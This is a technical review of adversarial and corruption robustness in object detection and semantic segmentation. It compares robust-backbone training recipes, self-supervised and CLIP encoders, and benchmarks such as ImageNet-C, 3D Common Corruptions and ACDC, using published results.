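The studies also use different measures. Pham and colleagues report a success rate and a measure of how much the picture has changed. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, divide the number of boxes after the attack by the number before it. If an attack makes the detector miss two pedestrians and report two false boxes elsewhere, this ratio is 1, the same as with no attack. They also report a measure of overlap, which would reflect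 the damage, but neither number converts into AP.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the detector's confidence threshold. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a study of attacks on physical objects, varied only this threshold. For a small version of Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, the success rate rose from 4.5% at a threshold of 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4. For RT-DETRv2, it rose from 34.7% at 0.1 to 68.6% at 0.7. AP avoids this problem by using the whole ranking of detections, but the engineer's car has to use one threshold, so she would need to test the detector at that threshold.

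An early attempt at a common test, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), proposed an evaluation framework and used it to compare four digital attacks. In February 2026, Winter, Martini and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, still blamed the lack of standardised evaluation for the slow progress of defences for detectors, and proposed a new benchmark. Researchers have not yet settled on a common test. Later that year, Lébé and colleagues reported AP50 on PASCAL VOC under ℓ2 attacks, while Jayasundara and colleagues reported COCO's AP under ten-step attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the two studies' scores can't be compared.

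## Reusing robust ImageNet classifiers in detectors and segmentation models

Two research groups have found that detectors and segmentation models withstand attacks much better if their backbone comes from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. This is the best evidence so far that robustness carries over from classification to harder tasks.

The recipe has three steps:

1. Adversarially train a classifier on ImageNet, usually with a budget of 4/255.
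2. Replace the layer that produces the class scores with a new head for boxes or pixel labels.
3. Adversarially train the whole model on the new task.

Earlier teams mostly began with an ordinary classifier, so their adversarial training started only at the third step. Beginning with an adversarially trained backbone is called robust initialisation, or a robust start, and the usual approach is called a clean start.

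### Segmentation: what a robust start saves

Croce and colleagues call the segmentation version PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Models Adversarial Training). Their most detailed comparison uses UPerNet, a segmentation model, with ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional backbone. They trained it on PASCAL VOC at 4/255 and tested it with SEA. The table gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and "attack steps" are the PGD steps on each image during training.

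| Start | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 50 | 93.4% / 77.4% | 2.6% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% / 75.9% | 86.7% / 60.8% | 50.2% / 21.0% |
| Clean | 2 | 300 | 93.1% / 76.3% | 86.5% / 59.6% | 44.1% / 16.6% |
| Clean | 5 | 50 | 91.9% / 73.1% | 86.7% / 59.0% | 65.3% / 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% / 75.2% | 88.6% / 64.9% | 71.7% / 34.6% |
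| Clean | 5 | 300 | 92.8% / 75.5% | 88.6% / 64.8% | 71.5% / 35.1% |

The first two rows differ only in initialization, and pixel accuracy at 4/255 rises from 2.6% to 86.7%. Croce and colleagues note that two attack steps and 50 epochs are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust. So a training recipe that works for classification failed on segmentation, but starting from a robust classifier's features helped a lot.

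Too little training probably explains much of the failure. Fifty epochs cover about 64 million pictures on ImageNet but only about 425,000 on PASCAL VOC, whose training set has 8,498. Two attack steps are also few when there are over 200,000 labels to change. With a clean start, either 300 epochs or five attack steps bring pixel accuracy back to about 86%. Raising the budget gradually might also help. According to *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), Ngnawé and colleagues found that it does when fine-tuning non-robust models, but Croce's group didn't try it.

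With five attack steps and 300 epochs, the clean start almost matches 50 epochs from a robust start. The robust start keeps a lead only at 12/255, where its pixel accuracy is 28.1% compared with 23.7%. On PASCAL VOC, the robust start therefore mainly reduces training time, by a factor of about six. This saving assumes that a robust ImageNet backbone is already available. The ImageNet training for this backbone ran for 300 epochs and, by a rough count, processed 34 times as many pixels as 300 epochs on PASCAL VOC.

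ADE20K is harder, with 150 classes and a background class. With five attack steps, training for 32 epochs from a robust start gave a pixel accuracy of 56.2% under attack at 4/255, compared with 52.2% for 128 epochs from a clean start. Extending the robust run to 128 epochs left pixel accuracy about the same but raised mIoU under attack from 13.7% to 17.2%. A robust start also helped Segmenter with a transformer backbone, ViT-S, which reached 55.3%, compared with 49.0% from a clean start. Croce and colleagues report no clean-start run longer than 128 epochs on ADE20K, so a longer one might catch up there too.

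### Detection: a similar gain and a larger cost

Li and colleagues adapted the third step for detectors. They train the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate, which makes each weight update smaller, so that training on boxes doesn't erase what the backbone learned on ImageNet. They also save computation with FreeAT, which uses each gradient calculation both to build the attack and to update the weights. FreeAT repeats this four times on each batch of pictures but makes a quarter as many passes through the data, so the total computation is close to that of normal training.

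FreeAT moves the perturbation by the full budget at each step. Steps this large made the AARD defence look robust in testing, but they seem good enough for training. A Faster R-CNN trained with FreeAT had an AP50 of 32.2% under A_cls, the attack on the class predictions, when the attack used small steps. Training with ten-step PGD gave 32.4% but took many times as much computation.

The table compares adversarial training that starts from a clean ResNet-50 backbone with training that starts from a robust one. Each cell gives AP50 for the clean backbone first, then for the robust one.

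| Detector, data set and budget | Clean pictures | A_cls | A_reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC, 8/255 | 58.5% → 69.7% | 19.0% → 32.2% | 40.3% → 51.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, MS-COCO, 4/255 | 41.2% → 49.3% | 18.6% → 25.5% | 33.7% → 40.5% |
| FCOS, MS-COCO, 4/255 | 35.6% → 46.6% | 17.7% → 25.2% | 33.9% → 44.4% |
| DN-DETR, MS-COCO, 4/255 | 44.8% → 49.1% | 18.4% → 27.7% | 43.6% → 43.8% |

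Starting from a robust backbone improves accuracy on clean images as well as under attack. An earlier study, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), had already found that robust backbones raise the clean AP of ordinary detectors, and both groups reused its ResNet-50. But robust detectors are still far less accurate than normal ones on clean images. A normally trained Faster R-CNN has a clean AP50 of 62.2% on MS-COCO, so using the robust detector means losing about 13 points on clean images to keep 25.5% under attack. The robust UPerNet loses only about 2 points of clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC.

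The exception is in the last row of the table, where starting DN-DETR from a robust classifier hardly changes AP50 under A_reg, the attack on box positions. FCOS gained over 10 points under the same attack, so the benefit can extend beyond class predictions, even though ImageNet classification doesn't teach a network where an object's edges are.

Adversarial training can make detectors more robust even without a robust backbone, so *PBCAT* (2025), a later defence that reuses the recipe, goes too far in calling robust backbones a requirement for its success. On MS-COCO, a normally trained Faster R-CNN keeps an AP50 of 0.1% under A_cls, and adversarial training that starts from a non-robust backbone raises this to 18.6%.

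Li and colleagues, however, found that more training couldn't make up for starting from a classifier trained only on clean images. When they extended adversarial training on PASCAL VOC tenfold, robustness levelled off well below what they got by starting from a robust classifier. This conflicts with the segmentation result, where six times the training was nearly enough. The two groups used different backbones, training budgets and training attacks, and any of these could be the reason.

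### Frozen backbones and learning rates

The rise from 19.0% to 32.2% on PASCAL VOC isn't due to the robust start alone, because Li and colleagues also changed the backbone learning rate and the optimiser between the two detectors. An optimiser, such as SGD or AdamW, is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN on clean pictures and under A_cls.

| Start | Backbone learning rate | SGD | AdamW |
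|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet classifier | full | 44.6% / 15.7% | 48.4% / 18.3% |
| Normally trained detector | full | 58.5% / 19.0% | 54.2% / 20.0% |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | full | 64.7% / 29.0% | 54.2% / 21.2% |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | one tenth | 67.9% / 31.1% | 69.7% / 32.2% |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | zero (frozen) | 61.9% / 28.8% | 64.5% / 30.0% |

With SGD at the full learning rate throughout, starting from a robust backbone instead of a cleanly trained one raises AP50 under attack from 19.0% to 29.0%, which accounts for 10 points of the 13-point gain. The other 3 points come from the lower backbone learning rate and the change of optimiser. No run combined a clean start with the lower backbone rate, so lowering the rate might have improved the clean-start detector too.

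The most informative version freezes the backbone's weights after ImageNet training and trains only the rest of the detector on attacked images. This detector still keeps an AP50 of 30.0%, only 2.2 points below the best version. Most of the robustness that a detector gets from this recipe must therefore already be in the features the backbone learned for classification.

Careless fine-tuning can destroy the backbone's robustness. When AdamW trains the backbone at the full learning rate, starting from a robust classifier adds only 1.2 points (21.2% compared with 20.0%). Lowering the backbone's rate to between a hundredth and a tenth of the full rate gave 30.8% to 32.2%, and a fifth gave 28.5%. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that classifiers hardened against image corruptions also lost their robustness after full fine-tuning on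 CIFAR-10.

A lower learning rate for the backbone isn't always necessary, though. The detector kept most of the benefit when trained with SGD at the full rate. Croce and colleagues trained UPerNet with AdamW, using the same rate for backbone and head, and starting from a robust backbone still raised their result from 2.6% to 86.7%. The engineer would have to try several rates on her own detector.

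### Attacks that transfer between detectors

Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the head. With a ResNet-50 backbone, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR have AP50 scores of 25.5%, 25.2% and 27.7% under A_cls, although they turn features into boxes in very different ways. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T raises each score by 4 to 7 points.

They also attacked one detector with perturbations made on another. Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt-T backbone has a clean AP50 of 55.4%, which drops to 32.4% under perturbations made on the detector itself. Perturbations made on FCOS with the same backbone reduce it to 36.3%, while those made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 reduce it only to 41.0%, even though the head is the same type. Attacks therefore transfer better between detectors that share a backbone than between detectors that share a head type. The difference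 is small for DN-DETR with ResNet-50, where attacks from other ResNet-50 detectors leave an AP50 of about 34% and attacks from ConvNeXt-T detectors leave 35% to 36%.

The detectors with the same backbone design also started from the same downloaded weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attacks transferred because of the design or the weights. This transfer is a drawback of public backbones for the engineer, because an attacker who guesses which one she used can build a detector on it, attack that detector, and expect the perturbations to work on hers. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical systems, raises the same concern about image encoders that many systems share.

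One explanation for the backbone's importance is that disturbances grow as they pass through a network. If each layer enlarged a disturbance by 20%, ten layers would enlarge it about sixfold, so suppressing it early helps. Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 classifier for 100 ImageNet classes. Adversarially training only the first half of the network gave 38.6% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 9.9% for training only the second half. The result fits the explanation, but both halves would be part of a detector's backbone, so it provides little evidence about detector heads.

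In a more practical test, Li and colleagues moved computation from the head to the backbone. They added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and shrank the heads enough that the detectors ran at least as fast as before. AP50 under A_cls rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points, but clean AP50 rose by about as much, so the new detectors may simply be better overall.

### Does a more robust classifier give a more robust detector?

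If robustness carries over through the backbone, the engineer might expect the classifier that ranks highest on ImageNet to work best. Li and colleagues tried three classifiers. Two of them share the ConvNeXt-T design but come from different teams, which used different adversarial training recipes. The table gives each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and the AP50 of the resulting detectors under A_cls on MS-COCO, both at 4/255.

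| Backbone | ImageNet, attacked | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 27.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T, first recipe | 44.4% | 29.8% | 29.5% | 28.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, second recipe | 48.8% | 32.4% | 31.7% | 32.0% |

The order is the same in every column. For Faster R-CNN, each extra point on ImageNet goes with an increase of a little over half a point in AP50.

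A comparison of two backbone designs is weak evidence for a general rule. ConvNeXt-T has about as many weights as ResNet-50 but larger filters and fewer activation functions, and its adversarial training was different. It also extracts better features from clean images, on which it raises Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 49.3% to 55.4%. A backbone that is better at everything would produce the same results even if robustness itself didn't carry over.

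Comparing the two ConvNeXt-T recipes removes the difference in design. Clean AP50 still rises with the second recipe, by 2.5 points for Faster R-CNN and 2.4 for FCOS, about as much as AP50 under attack does. DN-DETR supports the rule most clearly, because its clean AP50 rises by only 0.4 points while its AP50 under attack rises by 3.1.

In Croce and colleagues' segmentation tests on PASCAL VOC, using a newer model helped more than starting from a robust backbone. PSPNet initialized with a robust ResNet-50 backbone reached 81.5% pixel accuracy and 47.7% mIoU at 4/255, while UPerNet initialized with a clean ConvNeXt-T backbone reached 86.7% and 59.0%. The two models also have different heads, so the backbone may not account for the whole gap.

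On ADE20K, the order of the classifiers even reverses at an attack budget of 8/255. The robust ViT-S has 44.4% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, and the robust ConvNeXt-T has 49.5%. The segmentation models built on them have almost the same pixel accuracy at 4/255, about 55%, but at 8/255 the ViT-S model keeps 33.3% and the ConvNeXt-T model 26.4%. Testing the rule properly takes many more models than these, and rankings over larger collections provide separate evidence.

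### Self-supervised encoders and CLIP

Many newer systems take their features from a large general-purpose encoder such as DINO, which learns from images without labels, or CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. Developers often freeze the encoder and train only a small head for each task. If a robust encoder protected every head attached to it, developers would not need adversarial training for each task.

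Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, tested this idea with DINO and found almost no protection. They fine-tuned the encoder on ImageNet with DeACL, a method that needs no labels. DeACL trains a copy of the encoder so that its features for a clean picture match the original encoder's, and its features for an attacked picture match its own features for the clean one. They then froze the encoder, trained a single linear layer for each task, and attacked with EmbedAttack and SegPGD at 8/255. EmbedAttack changes the features as much as possible without using the linear layer, while SegPGD attacks the final pixel labels.

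| mIoU of the fine-tuned encoder | Clean | EmbedAttack | SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 24% | 14% | 1% |
| Cityscapes | 36% | 31% | 3% |
| PASCAL VOC | 51% | 30% | 2% |

A tester who used only EmbedAttack would have concluded that the Cityscapes model was quite robust. The attacks give different results because a head is more sensitive to some feature changes than to others. Suppose a linear head switches a pixel from "pedestrian" to "road" when one particular feature drops by 2. EmbedAttack may move the other features by 10 without changing that one, so the label stays the same. SegPGD follows the gradient through the head and finds the small change that switches the label. Depth estimation, where the model predicts each pixel's distance from the camera, had the same problem. Under an attack on the final output, the fine-tuned encoder's error was 1.71, barely below the ordinary encoder's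 1.79.

The encoder wasn't very robust as a classifier either, so these results don't show that robustness gets lost between classification and segmentation. Under PGD, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 2%. Its best accuracy under PGD was 23%, on STL10, a set of pictures drawn from ImageNet. Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that DeACL helps only if the fine-tuning pictures resemble the test pictures. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), a study of models that predict how an environment will change, gives some support to this. In that study, robust fine-tuning of the encoder worked better on pictures from the task than on a generic set such as ImageNet.

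The frozen backbone in the detection study did far better, but it was adversarially trained with labels, and the rest of the detector was adversarially trained too. Neither of the two main studies combined a robust backbone with a normally trained head, so the engineer can't assume that a robust backbone alone would protect her detector.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, none of them adversarially trained. The best, MoCoV3, averaged 40.5% accuracy on ImageNet across several attacks, compared with 34.5% for the supervised encoder. With frozen backbones, the gap shrank to 3.4 mIoU points in segmentation on PASCAL VOC and 0.5 AP points in person detection. DINO was slightly below the supervised encoder on ImageNet but had the highest detection score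 of all eight.

Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the task-specific parts of a model may override the robustness of its backbone, which is nearly the opposite of what Li's group concluded. Both findings can be right. Çağatan's encoders differ only slightly in robustness, and their scores are averages over attacks, some of them weak. An adversarially trained backbone differs from an ordinary one by 35 points or more under AutoAttack, and a gap that large could persist after a change of task even though a 6-point gap doesn't.

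The two standard methods for robust fine-tuning of CLIP are TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA uses class labels, while FARE keeps the features of attacked images close to the original encoder's features for the clean images. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested both on classification, captioning and answering questions about images. TeCoA was more robust on ImageNet and FARE on other classification datasets, so even within classification the better encoder depends on the images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested robust CLIP and DINO encoders on judging how similar two images look.

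There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of a robust CLIP encoder in a detector or a semantic segmentation model. The closest is in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers visual grounding, the task of locating what a sentence describes. It applied TeCoA and FARE to whole vision-language models and measured how much a further method added to them, which was about 5% for FARE. *Dithering Defense* (2026) includes segmentation with DINOv2, DINO's successor, but its defence changes the input image rather than the encoder.

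No published detector or segmentation model seems to start from a robust CIFAR classifier. Such a backbone would have been trained only on tiny images, which would prepare it poorly for street photographs. Li and colleagues note that most published work on adversarial training is still at the scale of CIFAR-10. That work can offer detectors a training method, but the method would have to be tried first on ImageNet and then on detection or segmentation, where two-step training has already failed once.

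## Noise, blur and weather: corruption tests across the three tasks

Fog, rain and motion blur will affect the engineer's pedestrian detector far more often than an attacker will. Tests for these common corruptions average a model's scores over a fixed list of image changes. The standard list comes from classification, where a picture keeps its label however blurred it is. Detection and segmentation teams later adopted it for tasks where the answer also includes a position.

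### How CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C work

ImageNet-C is the test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich made from ImageNet's validation pictures. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The 15 corruptions, at five severities each, produce 75 versions of every picture, or 3.75 million pictures in all. The corruption programs add random variation where possible, so no two pictures get the same fog cloud. Developers may not train on the 15 corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a model performs on corruptions absent from its training data. They can tune on four extra corruptions, one from each group. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10.

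Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ A(s, c)

where s runs over the five severities, E is the classifier's error rate and A is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. A second version, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean pictures.

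Suppose a classifier's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. These sum to 230 and 350, so the classifier's corruption error is 230/350, or 66%. If the clean error rates are 24% and 44%, fog adds 110 points to the classifier's sum and 130 to AlexNet's, so the relative corruption error is 110/130, or 85%. More than half of the classifier's lead over AlexNet in fog was already present on clean images.

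ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, with values from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass blur, while its clean error rate is 55% of AlexNet's. The newer classifiers did better on corrupted pictures because they were more accurate to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets.

### The same corruptions in detection and segmentation

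In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the 15 corruptions to PASCAL VOC, MS-COCO and Cityscapes. They averaged a detector's usual score over all corruptions and severities, then divided by its clean score to get the share it keeps. The calculation uses no reference detector, so a very hard corruption lowers the average. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

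| Data set and measure | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, AP50 | 80.5% | 48.6% | 60% |
| MS-COCO, AP | 36.3% | 18.2% | 50% |
| Cityscapes, AP | 36.4% | 12.2% | 33% |

The PASCAL VOC score uses a more lenient measure, so it isn't comparable with the other two. Those two share a measure, and the detector scores nearly the same on their clean images, but corruption lowers its score far more on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues suggest this is because Cityscapes has many small objects.

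For segmentation, Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, applied 19 corruptions to Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, producing almost 400,000 images. They found some of the original corruptions unrealistic and added their own. Their camera noise is stronger in dark areas, as in real cameras, and their lens blur grows towards the edges of the image. They adapted the corruption error to segmentation by replacing the error rate with 1 − mIoU and AlexNet with a small backbone, MobileNet-V2.

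The table shows mIoU on Cityscapes for five of their models. The first three are DeepLabv3+ with different backbones. The last column is a plain average over 18 corruptions. It excludes lens blur, which hardly affected most models.

| Model | Clean | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Snow | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0% | 49.0% | 6.4% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 47.4% | 33.4% |
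| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 56.6% | 6.5% | 27.4% | 12.0% | 55.9% | 38.3% |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6% | 60.9% | 14.9% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 64.1% | 45.1% |
| PSPNet | 78.8% | 53.2% | 11.0% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| GSCNN | 80.9% | 58.4% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 67.9% | 39.6% |

Noise, snow and JPEG compression, which destroy fine texture, lower the models' scores most. The scores understate the effect of noise, because Kamann and Rother averaged only the three mildest severities for noise but all five for the other corruptions. Under blur, the models missed distant people or labelled them as riders, a similar class in Cityscapes.

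### Do better models lose less?

Kamann and Rother's main finding is that better segmentation models usually lose less accuracy under corruption, unlike better classifiers. In the table, DeepLabv3+ loses an average of 38.6 points with MobileNet-V2 and 33.5 with Xception-71, which is also more accurate on clean pictures.

The rule does not hold outside DeepLabv3+. PSPNet matches Xception-71 on clean images but loses 43.9 points. In fog, Xception-71 loses 59% as many points as the MobileNet-V2 version, while PSPNet loses 180% as many. Across models outside the DeepLabv3+ family, relative damage rose slightly with clean performance, and Kamann and Rother note that this agrees with the result for classifiers. The difference between the tasks may therefore come partly from whether unrelated designs or versions of one design are compared. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that larger networks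 make classifiers more robust.

Whether more accurate object detectors are more robust to corruption depends on whether one measures the loss in points or as a share of clean AP. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with four backbones. Its clean AP rose from 36.3% to 41.3% across them, and it lost about 18 points with each. Hybrid Task Cascade, the strongest detector they tested, had a clean AP of 50.6% and also lost 18 points. None of these detectors is more robust than another by points lost, but the share of clean AP kept rises from 50% to 65% because the same loss is a smaller fraction of a higher score.

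Better heads didn't help, even by the second measure. Cascade R-CNN, which has a more elaborate head and a ResNet-50 backbone, fell from 40.4% to 20.1%, while Faster R-CNN with a larger backbone fell from 40.1% to 22.3%. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that a head can't recover information the backbone has lost. Li and colleagues came to a similar view about attacks on detectors.

Segmentation provides a counterexample, in which the module with the higher clean score was much less robust to noise. DeepLabv3+ has a module after the backbone that combines features at several scales. Kamann and Rother replaced it with the Dense Prediction Cell, which an automatic search had selected for accuracy on clean images. With an Xception-71 backbone, the replacement raised clean mIoU from 78.6% to 78.8% but lowered mIoU from 14.9% to 7.3% under Gaussian noise and from 10.8% to 2.8% under impulse noise.

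This design advice may not hold on other datasets, though. Atrous convolutions, filters that skip neighbouring pixels to cover a wider area, protected against blur on Cityscapes but not on PASCAL VOC. On ADE20K, the design choices that Kamann and Rother tested made little difference on average.

### Blur widths, moving edges and pixel noise

The meaning of a severity level depends on the size of the picture. A blur that spreads each point over 8 pixels covers 1/28 of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet picture and 1/256 of the width of a Cityscapes photograph. It looks much milder in the Cityscapes photograph, but it wipes out a pedestrian 8 pixels wide in either image. The blur's width relative to the picture is a fair guide for a classifier whose object fills the frame, but a detector's result depends on the width relative to each object.

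The effect of noise also depends on whether it is added before or after the picture is shrunk. Suppose a tester adds independent noise of about 40 brightness steps to every pixel of a 1,200 by 1,200 picture, and the detector then shrinks the picture to 300 by 300 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels. The noise falls to about 10 steps. If the tester shrinks the picture before adding the noise, it stays at about 40. Michaelis and colleagues adapted the corruption programs to pictures of any size, but the same program may not be equally hard on two different pictures.

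An attack budget limits how much an adversarial attack can change an image. A similar limit would not equalise corruptions, because the size of the change is a poor guide to the harm. Michaelis and colleagues compared the average pixel change caused by each corruption on PASCAL VOC with the share of AP50 that the detector kept. The correlation was weak and, unexpectedly, positive (r = 0.45), meaning the detector tended to do better under corruptions that changed the pixels more. Fog and brightness alter the whole picture but leave local structure in place, whereas impulse noise ruins scattered pixels and leaves the rest unchanged.

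Two of the 15 corruptions also move parts of the image. One of them, elastic distortion, stretches and squeezes small regions. This doesn't affect how classification is scored, since a stretched dog is still a dog. In detection and segmentation, the true boxes and pixel labels have to move with the image. Otherwise, a model that outlines a shifted pedestrian perfectly loses points, especially if the pedestrian is small.

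Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly forward by averaging enlarged copies of the picture. It is worse in large photographs because edges farther from the centre move more. At an enlargement of 10%, an edge 100 pixels from the centre moves 10 pixels, and an edge 1,000 pixels from the centre moves 100. The damage to an object therefore depends on where it is in the picture, and it isn't clear which of its blurred outlines should count as the true one. Kamann and Rother tested lens distortion instead of zoom blur, and distorted the labels to match the pictures.

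### Fog and motion blur with depth

In real fog, distant objects fade first. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern laid over the picture, with no information about distance. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the standard optical model instead:

I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β · d(x))

R is the clean image, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance from the camera to the object at pixel x, β is the density of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. With β = 0.02 per metre, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 82% of her contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. A uniform layer of fog would reduce both pedestrians' contrast equally, making the near one too hard to find or the far one too easy.

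Blur also depends on distance. To simulate camera motion, Kar and colleagues turn the image into a 3D point cloud, move a virtual camera along a short path and combine the views, so near objects smear more than distant ones. To simulate defocus, they divide the scene into layers by depth and blur each layer according to its distance from the one in focus. Their set has 20 corruptions, some of which, such as new light sources or one object hiding another, need a full 3D model of the scene. COCO and ImageNet have no depth data, so Kar and colleagues estimate it with a separate network, MiDaS.

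Where a 3D corruption has a counterpart in the older 2D set, its severities are matched so that both lower the average structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of perceived image quality, by the same amount. This doesn't guarantee that the two are equally hard. In tests by Michaelis and colleagues, SSIM was only weakly related to the share of AP50 that a detector kept (r = 0.48).

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tested COCO detectors on some of the 3D corruptions at severity 3. The detectors failed almost completely on 3D fog and both kinds of 3D motion blur, but kept reasonable scores on most other corruptions. Even so, the detectors' average scores on 3D corruptions correlated strongly with their averages on 2D ones. The paper therefore recommends the less demanding 2D set for comparing detectors, except in work on those particular 3D corruptions. That exception normally applies to detectors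 in cars. If every detector fails in 3D fog, the 2D test may still rank them correctly, but an engineer would not learn from it that her detector is useless in fog.

Michaelis and colleagues found a more gradual decline on Foggy Cityscapes, a data set with realistic synthetic fog at three densities, set by the attenuation coefficient β. Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 36.4% on the clean images to 30.2%, 25.1% and 18.7% at β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre.

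### Training pictures that resemble the test

In the detection study, Michaelis and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no extra labels. They added a copy of each training image, repainted with the texture of a random painting, so that the detector would rely less on texture and more on shape. Training on both versions raised Faster R-CNN's score on corrupted images from 48.6% to 56.2% on PASCAL VOC, from 18.2% to 20.4% on COCO and from 12.2% to 17.2% on Cityscapes. Scores on clean images fell by at most 1.7 points.

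The same study also tested whether a more robust backbone makes a detector more robust. The detectors started from a classifier trained on both ordinary and repainted ImageNet pictures, and were then trained only on ordinary detection pictures. Their scores rose from 45.7% to 50.6% on PASCAL VOC and from 15.5% to 16.0% on COCO. The starting scores were lower because these detectors had an older design. Some robustness to corruption carried over from the classifier, though barely any on COCO, and repainting the detection pictures themselves worked better on both data sets.

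Repainted pictures look nothing like the 15 corruptions, but many other training tricks alter pictures with noise, blur or changes of contrast, so the model has already seen changes like those in the test. To check for this, *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) adds a second test set for ImageNet and another for CIFAR-10, each with ten different corruptions, such as sparkles, checkerboards and the rippled light seen under water. The old and new ImageNet sets are about equally hard for an ordinary classifier, with error rates of 58.1% and 57.7%.

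Because the starting error is 58% on both sets, comparing the gains shows how much the old set overstates progress. Suppose a new training method lowers the error to 45% on the old set and 52% on the new one. The method gains 13 points on the old corruptions but only 6 on the new, so about half of the apparent progress probably comes from training pictures that resemble the old test. A real car will meet disturbances on neither list, and the smaller gain is the better forecast for those.

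Altered training images have to resemble the test corruptions fairly closely to help. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which training on one type of blur did not protect a classifier against other types. But a method can benefit from a close match without breaking the rule against training on the test corruptions, since the rule bans only those 15 programs, not similar ones. Kar and colleagues' own remedy uses training images with simulated focus blur, camera motion and lighting, and all three kinds are also in their test. An improvement on that test is therefore weaker evidence of general robustness than an improvement on real photographs would be.

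### Synthetic corruptions and real weather

Real bad weather is expensive to photograph and label, so it matters whether synthetic corruptions can replace it in tests. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this for segmentation with ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, in places similar to those in Cityscapes. For models trained on Cityscapes, they compared each model's mIoU on ACDC with its mIoU on Cityscapes pictures under the 15 synthetic corruptions at severity 3. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses the same comparison to argue that synthetic corruptions can replace real ones. It covers 76 segmentation models across several data sets, but the comparison could include only those trained on Cityscapes.

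| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the synthetic average is a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every condition. A correlation of 0.759 means that the synthetic average accounts for about 58% of the variation between models on ACDC. That makes it useful for a first selection, but two models of similar quality could easily rank in a different order on real roads.

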